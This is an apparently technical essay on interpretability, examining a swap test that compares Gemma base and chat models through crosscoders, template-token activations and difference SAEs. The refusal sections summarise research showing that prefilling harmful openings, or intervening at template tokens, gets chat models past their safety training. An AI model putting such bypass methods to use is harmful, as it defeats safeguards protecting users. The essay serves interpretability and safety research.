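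At a recovered share of 100 per cent, the altered run would match the chat model exactly. At zero, it would still be closer to the chat model than the base model is, because the None condition already uses the chat model's upper layers. Over the second to tenth tokens, the base model diverges from the chat model by 1.69, and None diverges by only 1.047. Over full replies, the figures are 0.482 and 0.282. The None condition therefore closes around two fifths of the gap between the models before any latent is added, and the recovered share measures only how much of the rest is closed.

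### Two versions of the formula

On a given token, let $\mathbf{p}_j = f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$ be latent $j$'s contribution to the base reconstruction and $\mathbf{q}_j = f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$ its contribution to the chat reconstruction. In this notation, the early version of the paper gives the altered activation as

$$\mathbf{h}_S = \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} \left(\mathbf{q}_j - \mathbf{p}_j\right)$$

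For each latent in the set, it takes out the base contribution and puts in the chat contribution. In a later version, Minder and colleagues leave out the subtraction:

$$\mathbf{h}_S = \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} \mathbf{q}_j$$

Omitting the subtraction makes little difference over most of the chat-only range because, as a footnote in the early version notes, the base decoder vector is almost zero. But a latent that only just qualifies as chat-only has a base vector a fifth as long as its chat vector. If both vectors point the same way, the first formula raises the latent's contribution from 0.2 to 1.0, and the second raises it from 0.2 to 1.2.

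The gap is wider for the BatchTopK crosscoder. To match the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents, the researchers take the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm differences, only 134 of which reach 0.9. A latent with a relative norm difference of 0.8 has a base vector 0.4 times as long as its chat vector, so the second formula would raise its contribution from 0.4 to 1.4.

The best evidence for which formula the experiments used is the condition that the paper calls *All*, in which $S$ contains every latent in the dictionary. The researchers describe it as the chat reconstruction plus the base error:

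$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{all}}(x) = \widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}}(x) + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}(x)$$

To get there from the first formula, split the base activation into its reconstruction and its error. Subtracting every latent's base contribution empties the reconstruction, except for the constant $\mathbf{b}^{\text{base}}$, and adding every chat contribution rebuilds the chat reconstruction in its place. The result is $\mathbf{h}_{\text{all}}$ up to a fixed vector, $\mathbf{b}^{\text{base}} - \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}}$, which is the same on every token. (The equality is exact if the swap exchanges the two constants as well, a detail that the formula omits.)

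The second formula adds the chat contributions without removing the base reconstruction, so a concept that both models hold at 1.0 ends up at 2.0. It therefore can't produce the All condition as the paper defines it. The experiments very probably used the subtracting form, at least for All, and it would have been odd to use another form for the smaller sets. The second formula seems to be a simplification for chat-only latents, and the difference matters mainly if someone reuses it for latents with longer base vectors.

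With the subtraction in place, All also transfers changes unrelated to chat-only latents. A shared latent's two decoder vectors have similar lengths but may point in different directions. Their cosine similarity is above 0.9 for 90 per cent of shared latents in the L1 crosscoder, but for only 61 per cent in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Swapping the remaining shared latents turns a concept the base model already had to its direction in the chat model. All could therefore have a high recovered share even if the chat-only latents contribute little.

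### What genuine, shrunk and decoupled latents should do

Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling both produce latents with a zero base vector, but the swap should affect them differently. In an illustrative example that doesn't come from Minder and colleagues, the chat activation on a token contains 1.0 unit of a concept, and swapping in a chat-only latent adds 1.0 unit.

| Latent | Concept in base activation | Concept after the swap | Distance from chat level, before | Distance from chat level, after |
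|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Shrunk | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Decoupled, both models have the concept | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Adding the genuine latent to the base activation supplies what was missing. Adding the shrunk latent overshoots, because the base activation already contains the 0.3 units that the dictionary left in the error, but it still brings the activation closer to the chat model's. Adding the decoupled latent duplicates a concept that was already at the right level, which moves the activation away from the chat model's by as much as the genuine latent moved it closer.

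The effect of the second copy depends on the upper layers. If a layer contributes to a refusal once a concept passes some threshold, it may respond the same way at 1.0 and at 2.0, and the swap changes nothing. If its response grows with the concept, the output becomes more extreme than the chat model's and the divergence rises. Swapping in a decoupled latent can also reduce the divergence on some tokens and raise it on others. If the latent is active on 90 tokens and the base model already has the concept on 60 of them, the swap adds the missing concept on 30 tokens and doubles it on the other 60.

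The row for the shrunk latent understates how well it would do in an L1 crosscoder. In the simplified loss that illustrated Complete Shrinkage, the penalty that deletes the base vector also lowers the chat contribution from 1.0 to 0.7, so the swap takes the shrunk concept from 0.3 to 1.0. The genuine latent reaches only 0.7. Under this loss, a completely shrunk latent can never overshoot, because any penalty large enough to delete a base component of 0.3 also lowers the chat contribution by at least 0.3. Real dictionaries are more complicated, because one latent covers many tokens with different amounts of the concept and other latents change how much is left to explain. But I don't expect Complete Shrinkage alone to make a latent perform badly in a swap.

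 Latent Decoupling is the artifact that the test should punish.

Minder and colleagues rank latents by the sum of their positions on the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio. If the latents at the bottom of that ranking do badly, the test can't show which of the two artifacts is responsible.

The harm from decoupling also depends on which other latents are in the set. Suppose a base-only twin represents the concept for the base model. If the set contains both latents, the formula subtracts the twin's 1.0 unit and adds the chat-only latent's 1.0 unit, which leaves the concept at the correct level. The All set therefore avoids double counting. A set with only chat-only latents counts the concept twice, and could in principle widen the gap between base and chat behaviour even in a dictionary where the All set closes much of it.

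### Adding latents and removing them

Adding latents to a base activation is a test of sufficiency. It shows whether they are enough, given everything else in that activation, to move the output towards the chat model's. Removing them from the chat model's own activation would be a test of necessity. The altered activation would then be

$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) - \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

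and a large divergence from the unaltered chat model would show that its output depends on the latents.

Adding a latent to the base activation and removing it from the chat activation can give different results. Suppose the upper layers produce a refusal when either of two latents is active. Adding one to the base activation is enough for a refusal, but removing one from the chat activation has no effect because the other is still there. If a refusal requires both latents, adding one does nothing, while removing one stops the refusal. For the same reason, the shares that latents recover individually can't simply be added together. Two latents that each recover 10 per cent alone may recover 10 or 40 per cent together.

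Removal is also a poor test of whether a concept is new. Removing a decoupled latent from the chat activation lowers the concept from 1.0 to 0 and may change the output a lot, even though the base model has the concept too. Adding the latent is more informative, because a second copy doesn't help if the concept is already present at full strength.

Minder and colleagues have one condition that amounts to a removal test, although they introduce it for another purpose. In the *Error* condition, they combine the base reconstruction with the chat error:

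$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{error}}(x) = \widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}(x) + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) - \left(\widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}}(x) - \widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}(x)\right)$$

The Error condition measures how much of the behavioural difference lies in what the dictionary fails to capture. It is equivalent to taking the chat activation and setting every latent back to its base version. The All condition transfers the part of the difference between the base and chat activations that the latents capture, and Error transfers the rest. The shares of the behavioural difference they recover need not sum to 100 per cent, because the upper layers don't respond in proportion to what they receive. The test has no condition that sets only the chat-only latents back to their base versions.

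### Limits of the design

An encoder computes the latent strengths from the chat activation. For example, with a latent for false statements by the user, the chat model's lower layers may have already detected the falsehood. The encoder then reads this information from the chat activation, and the swap writes it into the base activation. An improvement shows that the upper layers use this information, but not that the base model could have worked out when to apply the latent. As long as every token requires a full run of the chat model, the swap can't achieve the practical aim of turning the base model into the chat model with little compute.

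In an extreme case, the encoder could supply the entire difference between the base and chat activations. Suppose a dictionary had two latents for each of the 2,304 coordinates of a Gemma activation, one whose strength was the amount by which the chat value exceeded the base value and one for the amount by which it fell short. If all 4,608 latents had a base vector of zero, adding them to the base activation would produce the chat activation exactly. The recovered share would be 100 per cent and every latent would have a perfect chat-only score, although none would need to represent a concept. Sparsity rules out such a dictionary in practice, but the recovered share still measures how much of the relevant difference a set of latents transfers, and evidence that the individual latents mean something has to come from elsewhere.

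A second limit is that the altered model only predicts each next token of a reply the chat model has already written. Once that reply has begun with an apology, even a base model will probably predict a refusal, so a low divergence on later tokens is weak evidence about whether the altered model would have refused. The altered model's mistakes also can't accumulate, as they would if it had to continue from its own words. The early tokens are more informative, but the early average leaves out the first one, which may determine whether a reply opens with help or an apology.

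The researchers also ran the test for the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with many chatbots. The results were qualitatively similar, with narrower confidence intervals because the sample was larger. But Gemma did not write these replies, so they are unlike the text it would produce, and they are also fixed.

The chat model's upper layers never received mixed activations in training, so part of the divergence under None may reflect a general mismatch between base activations and chat layers rather than a particular missing concept. A latent that is active on nearly every token and corrects a constant offset could then remove a fair share of the divergence without representing anything recognisable as chat behaviour. The mismatch can also hide a real effect if the upper layers use a latent only in combination with others that the swap left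 out. Adding vectors of the same lengths in random directions would help show how sensitive the upper layers are to any disturbance. The baselines that Minder and colleagues list don't include this control, but comparing two equally large sets of latents from the same dictionary partly serves the same purpose.

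## Case 1: swapping in every latent, or only what the dictionary misses

Minder and colleagues measured how much of the behavioural difference the whole dictionary can transfer, which in practice limits what any smaller set of latents can do. On their 512 Gemma conversations, they compared the None condition with All, which swaps in every latent, and Error, which transfers only what the dictionary misses.

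### What each condition recovers

Swapping in every latent (All) removes 59 per cent of the None divergence over full replies and 78 per cent over the early tokens, with almost the same results for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. Swapping in only the error removes slightly more than All over full replies. Over the early tokens it removes clearly less, 52 per cent with the L1 crosscoder and 45 per cent with BatchTopK.

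| Run | Divergence, full replies | Divergence, tokens 2 to 10 | Recovered share, full replies | Recovered share, tokens 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model on its own | 0.482 | 1.69 | – | – |
| None | 0.282 | 1.047 | 0% | 0% |
| All | about 0.12 | about 0.23 | 59% | 78% |
| Error, L1 | slightly below All | about 0.50 | slightly above 59% | 52% |
| Error, BatchTopK | slightly below All | about 0.58 | slightly above 59% | 45% |

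The divergences for All and Error follow from the None values and the percentages. Over the early tokens, Error leaves more than twice as much divergence as All. The difference looks smaller in the recovered shares, because Error's 45 or 52 per cent is well over half of All's 78 per cent.

The two crosscoders tie under All, even though one labels 3,176 latents chat-only and the other labels 134. The number of chat-only labels evidently has little to do with how much of the behavioural difference a dictionary captures. The BatchTopK crosscoder reconstructs held-out activations somewhat better, but that doesn't give it an advantage here.

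The full-reply average mostly reflects later tokens, even though each has a smaller divergence. Suppose every reply had 200 tokens, and ignore the special position of the first. Under None, the nine early tokens would contribute 9 × 1.047 = 9.4 to a total of 200 × 0.282 = 56.4, or about a sixth. All recovers 78 per cent of the divergence on the early tokens and 59 per cent overall, so it would recover about 55 per cent on the remaining tokens. The dictionary therefore transfers the start of a reply much better than the rest.

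### Why the shares add up to more than 100 per cent

The shares for All and Error add up to 123 per cent (BatchTopK) or 130 per cent (L1) over the early tokens, and to nearly 120 per cent over full replies. This may look like a mistake, since All and Error split the difference between the two activations into two parts with nothing left over. To see why it isn't one, call the two parts

$$\mathbf{r} = \widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{chat}} - \widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}, \qquad \mathbf{s} = \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{chat}} - \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}^{\text{base}}$$

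The chat activation equals the base activation plus $\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{s}$. The None condition lacks both $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{s}$, All lacks only $\mathbf{s}$ (ignoring the decoders' constants), and Error lacks only $\mathbf{r}$.

For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in the output. Write $\|\mathbf{r}\|$ and $\|\mathbf{s}\|$ for the sizes of the two parts, measured by how far each shifts the output. The divergences are then proportional to

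$$D_{\text{none}} = \|\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{s}\|^2, \qquad D_{\text{all}} = \|\mathbf{s}\|^2, \qquad D_{\text{error}} = \|\mathbf{r}\|^2$$

and the two recovered shares add up to

$$R_{\text{all}} + R_{\text{error}} = 1 + \frac{2\,\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{s}}{\|\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{s}\|^2}$$

The sum is 100 per cent only if the two parts shift the output in unrelated directions. If they shift it in the same direction and each accounts for half the distance, transferring either one leaves half the distance and a quarter of the divergence. Each then recovers 75 per cent, for a total of 150 per cent. If they shift it in opposing directions, the total is below 100 per cent.

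By this reasoning, the latents and the error in Minder and colleagues' experiment push the output partly in the same direction, as we would expect if the dictionary captured some chat concepts only in part. In the Complete Shrinkage example, an L1 latent rebuilt 0.7 of a concept that the chat activation held at 1.0, so the other 0.3 stayed in the chat error. The L1 crosscoder's higher total fits this explanation, but shrinkage can't fully explain the result, because BatchTopK has no L1 penalty and its total is also well over 100. The squared approximation is also only a rough guide at a divergence as large as 1.047.

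The All results look less impressive under the same approximation. If divergence grows with the square of the distance, recovering 78 per cent of the divergence leaves about 47 per cent (√0.22) of the distance to the chat model's output, and recovering 59 per cent leaves about 64 per cent.

### Why the opening tokens differ most

The divergence under None is 3.7 times as large over the early tokens as over full replies. For the base model on its own, the factor is 3.5. At the start of a reply, the text gives little indication of what kind of document it is. A base model may give some probability to another question or a change of speaker, while the chat model begins to answer. A few words later, the text includes the start of an answer, which the base model learned to continue in pretraining.

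Minder and colleagues say the early concentration confirms an earlier result about safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer from a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo. They computed the divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B at each token of those answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

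They also showed that the opening words of a reply can by themselves greatly change how often a model gives harmful answers. The Gemma 7B base model gave harmful answers to 85.4 per cent of the instructions. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 1.0 per cent, about as low as for the chat model. For the Llama base model, it fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. When they started the chat models' replies with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50 per cent.

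Qi and colleagues attribute this to the way developers train for safety. Human-written demonstrations rarely begin with harmful content and then turn into a refusal, so a model trained to imitate them sees few examples of recovering from a harmful opening. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what it would write after one.

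Their experiment is stronger evidence for shallow training than the 512 conversations are. A deeply trained chat model should keep giving a harmful answer low probability, so the divergence should stay high throughout the answer. In Minder and colleagues' data, the chat model wrote the text, so the base model could start to predict it well after a few tokens, however deeply chat-tuning had changed the chat model. The divergence is largest in the same place in both results, but the reasons may differ.

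How far into a reply the effect reaches also depends on how the model was trained. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training order with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Averaged over 200 rejected replies, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. Between positions 20 and 100, mean suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The comparison covers only safety behaviour in three models, but it suggests that a swap test on a differently trained chat model could find more of the difference later in the reply.

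### How a small error can carry so much behaviour

It is less clear why the dictionary does better on early tokens than on late ones. Early tokens may be easier to reconstruct. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, excluded the first 200 tokens of every text from their measurements because earlier work had found those tokens easier for SAEs to reconstruct. If a user's request is short, the start of the reply falls within those 200 tokens. The early differences may also consist of distinct concepts, such as whether to refuse, which would suit a sparse dictionary better than gradual differences in style. Nobody appears to have tested either explanation on these crosscoders.

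The strong result for Error is easier to understand. A crosscoder is trained to rebuild two activations, and most of what they contain is common to both models. Suppose the common part has a variance of 100 and chat-tuning adds an unrelated component with a variance of 10. A dictionary that rebuilt the common part perfectly but missed the added component would explain all of the base model's variance and 91 per cent of the chat model's (100 out of 110). Both figures are better than those of the real crosscoders. But every latent would contribute the same amount to both models, so All would recover nothing and Error would recover everything.

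Conversely, if a dictionary misses the same thing in both models, All loses nothing, because the base error it keeps already contains the missing part. A difference between the two models' errors lowers the recovered share, and variance explained doesn't measure that difference.

Engels and colleagues found that the upper layers respond to the errors of ordinary SAEs rather than ignoring them as noise. The SAEs they tested included a set trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, next to the layer that Minder and colleagues used. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error on it and split the error into the part that the map predicts and the part that it doesn't. Then they put each part's effect into the running model and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Both parts increased the loss in proportion to their size.

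Earlier work had raised the opposite worry, that SAE errors are unnaturally disruptive. Gurnee (2024) found that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions harmed predictions more than random changes of the same size. In two follow-up studies, the gap disappeared when the comparison instead used changes in the direction from one real activation to another. This suggests that an SAE's error affects the model about as much as an ordinary difference between activations of the same size, which makes it less surprising that a crosscoder's error carries real chat behaviour. The evidence is indirect, because each study examined the error for a single model, while the swap test depends on how two models' errors differ.

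A larger dictionary would probably capture some of the error, but perhaps not all of it. Engels and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, the part of the error their linear map could not predict made up a roughly constant share of the variance across SAE sizes when the number of active latents was fixed. A new SAE trained on that part also reconstructed its target less well, and produced less interpretable latents, than one trained on the predictable part. They take this as a sign that the unpredictable part contains fewer concepts not yet represented by a latent.

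### The limit on any choice of latents

Minder and colleagues describe All as the lowest divergence that the crosscoder can theoretically achieve. A smaller set could beat it if some of the omitted latents moved the output the wrong way. Adding latents at more than their measured strength might also help a little, since the latents and the error seem to move the output in a similar direction. But either improvement would depend on a lucky cancellation, so All is a reasonable limit in practice.

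Even a perfect method for choosing latents should therefore recover at most about 59 per cent of the gap over full replies and 78 per cent over the early tokens. A set that recovered 30 per cent over the early tokens would have recovered 38 per cent of what the entire dictionary can (30 out of 78). If a set of chat-only latents recovers little, the labels may be wrong, or the dictionary may have left the relevant difference in its error, which no ranking of latents can recover. Better labels would help only with the first problem, while the second calls for a different dictionary, such as a difference SAE, which learns directly from the difference between the two activations and can recover more of the gap.

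## Case 2: swapping chat activations at the template tokens only

Minder and colleagues also ran the swap test with only part of the dictionary. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm differences and ranked them by their Latent Scaling ratios. Swapping in the most chat-specific half removed about 50 per cent of the None divergence over the early tokens. Many of the top-ranked latents are active mainly on template tokens, the fixed tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's, so their effect might depend less on the concepts they represent than on where in the conversation they act. To test how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues used a swap that doesn't involve the crosscoder.

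### Template tokens in a Gemma conversation

Take a conversation in which the user writes "Hi" and Gemma's chat model replies "Hello". Apart from a marker that opens every text, it consists of twelve tokens:

| Position | Tokens | Template tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | start-of-turn marker, "user", line break | Yes |
| 4 | "Hi" | No |
| 5–9 | end-of-turn marker, line break, start-of-turn marker, "model", line break | Yes |
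| 10 | "Hello" | No |
| 11–12 | end-of-turn marker, line break | Yes |

A longer exchange has the same ten template tokens. If the request is 30 tokens and the reply is 200, the template tokens make up about 4 per cent of the conversation.

In these models, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position. The activations at positions 1 to 3 are therefore the same whatever the user writes. Positions 5 to 9 come after the request, so their activations can contain information about it, even though the tokens themselves never change.

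### How many chat-only latents are active there

For 40 per cent of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder (about 54 of 134), more than half of the tokens on which the latent is active are template tokens. This is far more latents than chance would produce, since template tokens are a small part of a typical conversation and ordinary web text has none.

The chat-only latents that do best on Latent Scaling are the most concentrated on template tokens. In both crosscoders, most of those with low error and reconstruction ratios are active mainly on these tokens, so ranking latents by chat-specificity also partly ranks them by where they activate.

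A latent that is active on template tokens may represent something the chat model has computed about the request by that point, rather than the template itself. For example, the latent for questions about the model's personal experiences reaches a strength of 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?" Both prompts have the same template tokens, so the difference must come from the question.

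The concentration may also partly explain why Kissane's crosscoder has only 265 chat-only latents. Minder and colleagues tentatively attribute the low count to the missing chat template and the smaller dictionary. A rough calculation indicates that the missing template alone would not be enough. In their L1 crosscoder, 4.3 per cent of latents are chat-only, and the same percentage of Kissane's 16,384 latents would be about 706. If 40 per cent of those depended on the template (borrowing the BatchTopK figure), removing them would leave about 420, still well above 265. The smaller dictionary could account for some of the remaining difference.

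### The position swap

The test gives the upper layers of the chat model the full chat activation at template tokens and the base activation everywhere else:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{template}}(x) = \begin{cases} \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) & \text{if the last token of } x \text{ is a template token} \\ \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rest of the procedure matches the ordinary swap test. The KL divergence from the unaltered chat model is 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over the early tokens. The None values are 0.282 and 1.047, so the recovered shares are about 15 per cent and 52 per cent. Minder and colleagues describe these results as equal to or slightly better than those for the most chat-specific half of the latents. They also included this swap when they repeated the tests on LMSYS-Chat.

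Changing the activations at about eight template positions removes half of the divergence over the early tokens. This is striking because the swap doesn't directly alter any of the activations from which the model predicts those tokens. The model predicts the second token of the reply from the activation at the first, the third from the second, and so on, and the upper layers receive base activations at all of these ordinary tokens. The chat activations at the template tokens can influence the predictions only through attention, which lets a layer read from earlier positions.

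The effect fades quickly. Based on the two averages, the position swap would recover about 8 per cent of the divergence after the tenth token if replies were 200 tokens long, and about 12 per cent if they were 400. Swapping in every latent recovers about 55 per cent of the later divergence under the 200-token assumption. One likely reason is that swapping in every latent also changes the activations at the reply tokens, while the position swap leaves a growing number of base activations between the template and the token being predicted.

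### Why the first reply token is left out

The model predicts the first token of the reply from the last template token, the line break after "model". (This line break must therefore count as a template token, although the paper's glossary gives only turn markers and role names as examples.) The position swap puts the chat model's activation at that position, so the prediction is almost the same as the chat model's and the divergence is nearly zero.

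Including the first token would give the position swap an advantage that no set of latents could match. Suppose the None divergence on that token were 2.0, a latent swap removed half of the divergence on every token, and the position swap removed all of it on the first. Including the first token in the average over the first ten would then raise the position swap's recovery from 52 to 60 per cent and leave the latent swap's at 50 per cent.

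The divergence on the first token is near zero, even though its prediction can still draw on the user's message through attention, and the activations there come from the base model. Either the template tokens already hold most of the information that determines the chat model's first word by layer 13, or the base model's activations on the message supply the rest well enough. The swap can't distinguish between these explanations, but both mean that the first word depends very little on chat-specific activations within the message.

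### What the position swap transfers, and what it misses

The position swap transfers much more at each template token than a set of latents does, because it replaces the whole activation, including changes in shared latents and the crosscoder's error. In Case 1, the error alone recovered 45 per cent of the early divergence for BatchTopK, so it could account for a good part of the position swap's 52 per cent. Swapping every latent at only the template tokens would measure how much of the effect the dictionary can transfer there, but the published results don't include this condition.

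The swap leaves no chat information missing at the template tokens, so the information that is still missing must enter at the user's message or the reply. A better crosscoder therefore could not close the remaining gap of 48 per cent over the early tokens by representing the template tokens more accurately. Part of that gap may also come from the general mismatch between base activations and chat layers at the message and reply positions.

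The results for the full dictionary also show that the template tokens don't account for all of the chat behaviour. Swapping in every latent recovers 78 per cent over the early tokens, although it leaves out the chat error even at the template. It almost certainly does better than the template-only swap because it also transfers useful information at ordinary tokens. Minder and colleagues say that the concentration of chat behaviour in template tokens is "not the complete picture".

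### Concepts or positions

The position swap and the latent swap score similarly, which can be read in two ways. In the more favourable reading, the chat model stores important information at the template tokens, and the top-ranked latents capture that information and break it into concepts. The position swap would then confirm that the crosscoder found the right part of the activation.

On the less favourable interpretation, bringing the template activations closer to the chat model's is enough to improve the output, and the division into latents matters little. Any set of latents that acts strongly at those positions might do well, even if none of them represents a coherent concept. High-ranked latents could then outperform low-ranked ones simply because they act more on the template tokens. Comparing the top and bottom halves of a ranking doesn't rule this out, because the halves contain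 the same number of latents but may differ in how often those latents are active on template tokens.

Minder and colleagues don't report how many latents in the most chat-specific half of the BatchTopK set are template latents, so it is unclear how serious this objection is. The half contains 1,588 latents, but the 40 per cent figure covers only the 134 that count as chat-only. That gives about 54 template latents, or 3 per cent of the half. If the 1,454 latents that aren't chat-only are active mostly on ordinary tokens, position may explain only a small part of the result. But the 54 could matter out of proportion to their number, because they include some of the most chat-specific latents and are active where the model prepares its reply.

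The scores also don't show that the two swaps transfer the same information. Two interventions could each recover half of the divergence by supplying different parts of the missing information.

### Evidence from refusals

Research on refusals supports the idea that template tokens hold information about the request. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied six chat models, including the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They focused on the template tokens between the user's request and the reply (positions 5 to 9 in the example), which they call the template region.

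They first measured where each model's attention goes just before it begins to reply. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same token length and compared the attention on the request with the attention on the template region. On harmful requests, attention shifted systematically from the request to the template. This is only suggestive, because a model can attend to a token without that token having much effect on its output.

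The researchers tested this more directly with a patching experiment. They ran a model on a harmless request, saved its activations from one region, and inserted them while the same model processed a harmful request. They measured the effect as the change in the probability that the model complied. For example, if patching raised that probability from 5 to 65 per cent, the effect would be 60 percentage points. Across the six models, patching the template region had a larger effect than patching the request itself.

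This result makes a purely positional explanation less plausible for refusals. Minder and colleagues swap activations between the base and chat models, so some of the improvement could come from correcting a constant difference in how the two models process the turn markers. Leong and colleagues instead swap activations between two requests within one model. The template tokens are the same in both runs, so any such constant difference would cancel out. The patch must therefore change information that the model has gathered from the request.

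Leong and colleagues argue that this makes safety training fragile, because an attack only has to disturb the information at a few positions. In further experiments, they made models comply with unaltered harmful requests by intervening only in the template region. They also found that common jailbreak attacks strongly interfere with the signs of harmfulness in that region.

The information at the template tokens may not be tied to the start of a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that activations at the tokens introducing the model's turn contain a strong signal of whether the content is harmful. The researchers also reinserted these tokens partway through a reply, and the later they did this, the easier it was to separate harmful from harmless content. Template tokens may therefore lead the model to summarize its assessment of the conversation so far, wherever they occur.

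The findings on refusals fit the view that a latent active on template tokens can represent something meaningful about a request. But neither study uses a crosscoder, so the findings don't show that the crosscoder's latents do this. They also concern harmful content, whereas the swap test uses general requests, where the relevant information may be about format, length or tone.

### How to separate the two explanations

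To help separate the effect of the latents from the effect of their position, researchers could swap in the most chat-specific half of the latents at the template tokens only, then at all other tokens only. If the first swap recovered nearly all of the original 50 per cent and the second almost none, the latents' effect would depend on the template positions. If the second swap still recovered a large share, position could not be the whole explanation.

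Researchers could test whether the concepts matter at a given position by comparing high- and low-ranked latents that are active on template tokens equally often and contribute vectors of similar length. If the high-ranked latents did clearly better, that would be good evidence for the ranking. If both groups did equally well, any advantage of high-ranked latents in the ordinary swap test would probably come from where they act or how much they change the activation.

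Another useful test would swap in template activations from a conversation with a different request. If the recovered share stayed the same, this would suggest that the chat model's upper layers depend mainly on a signal that the input is a chat. A large drop would show that they also depend on information about the particular request, the kind of information the interpretable chat-only latents appear to represent.

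## Case 3: the same test on dictionaries trained another way

Even with every latent swapped in, a crosscoder removes only about 60 per cent of the None divergence over full replies. In June 2025, three members of the group that designed the swap test tried two other dictionaries (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*). One was an SAE trained on chat activations, and the other was a *difference SAE*, trained on chat activations minus base activations. The difference SAE did much better, though its training objective is also much closer to what the test measures.

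### Why they doubted the crosscoder

BatchTopK removes most of the false chat-only latents, but the crosscoder is still biased towards shared latents. Suppose each activation of a latent lowers the error by the same amount in every model that has the concept. A shared latent active on 1 per cent of tokens then lowers the total error as much as a chat-only latent active on 2 per cent. This bias makes it harder to find rare behaviour that fine-tuning introduced.

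The high activation frequencies of the crosscoder's chat-specific latents fit this account, and Dumas and colleagues found no such pattern in either SAE.

Latent Scaling also made the crosscoder less necessary. The method needs only a latent's activation strengths and one direction, so researchers can use it to look for chat-specific latents in a dictionary without paired decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues had already conceded that this makes the crosscoder's relevance questionable.

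### The two alternatives

The chat SAE is an ordinary BatchTopK SAE trained on the chat model's layer 13 activations. The researchers use Latent Scaling to find the latents that are mostly absent from the base model. Here they use a single ratio, fitted to each model's whole activation, instead of separate ratios for the reconstruction and the error.

This approach can miss cases where the chat model uses an old concept in new contexts. Suppose the chat model uses a concept on 100 tokens and the base model uses it on 60 of those. The chat SAE can represent the concept with one latent that is active on all 100 tokens, which gets a ratio of 0.6 and looks mostly shared. A crosscoder can instead use a chat-only latent for the 40 tokens where only the chat model uses the concept.

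The difference SAE takes the difference between the two activations as its input:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}(x) = \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x), \qquad \widetilde{\boldsymbol{\delta}}(x) = \mathbf{b} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

Anything the two models represent identically cancels before training starts. In the example, the concept cancels on 60 tokens and remains on 40, so a latent for it would be active only on those 40, where the chat model's use of the concept is new.

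A latent in a difference SAE always describes a change, which may be to a concept the base model already has. If the base activation contains 1.0 unit of a concept and the chat activation contains 1.5, the difference is 0.5. The latent's contribution must be doubled to match the base activation and tripled to match the chat activation, which gives a ratio of 0.67. If chat-tuning instead weakens the concept from 1.0 to 0.5, the ratio is 2. A cut-off at a low ratio therefore selects concepts that are nearly new in the chat model and excludes most of those that chat-tuning strengthened or suppressed.

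Dumas and colleagues also tested an SAE trained on the base model, with strengths computed from chat activations. They couldn't interpret the latents that Latent Scaling picked out, and they suggest that template tokens may have interfered or that the SAE was too small.

### Putting them through the swap test

A footnote in the post confirms that the crosscoder's full swap subtracts the base reconstruction. The difference SAE needs no subtraction because its output is already an estimate of the change:

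$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{all}}(x) = \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x) + \widetilde{\boldsymbol{\delta}}(x), \qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{error}}(x) = \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) - \widetilde{\boldsymbol{\delta}}(x)$$

For a smaller set of latents, the swap adds only their contributions. The test makes sense for the chat SAE only with such a set, because adding all its latents to a base activation would duplicate every shared concept.

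| Dictionary | All latents | Error only | Chat-specific latents only (ratio below 0.3 or 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | about 60% | about 60% | about 10–20% |
| Chat SAE | – | – | about 10–20% |
| Difference SAE | 88% | 30% | over 40% to 60% |
| Difference SAE with 2,304 latents | 82% | – | 37% (below 0.3), 55% (below 0.6) |

The crosscoder's 60 per cent matches its earlier result for full replies, so these figures are probably averages over full replies too. By the squared approximation from Case 1, the difference SAE leaves about 35 per cent (√0.12) of the distance to the chat model's output, and the crosscoder leaves nearly two thirds.

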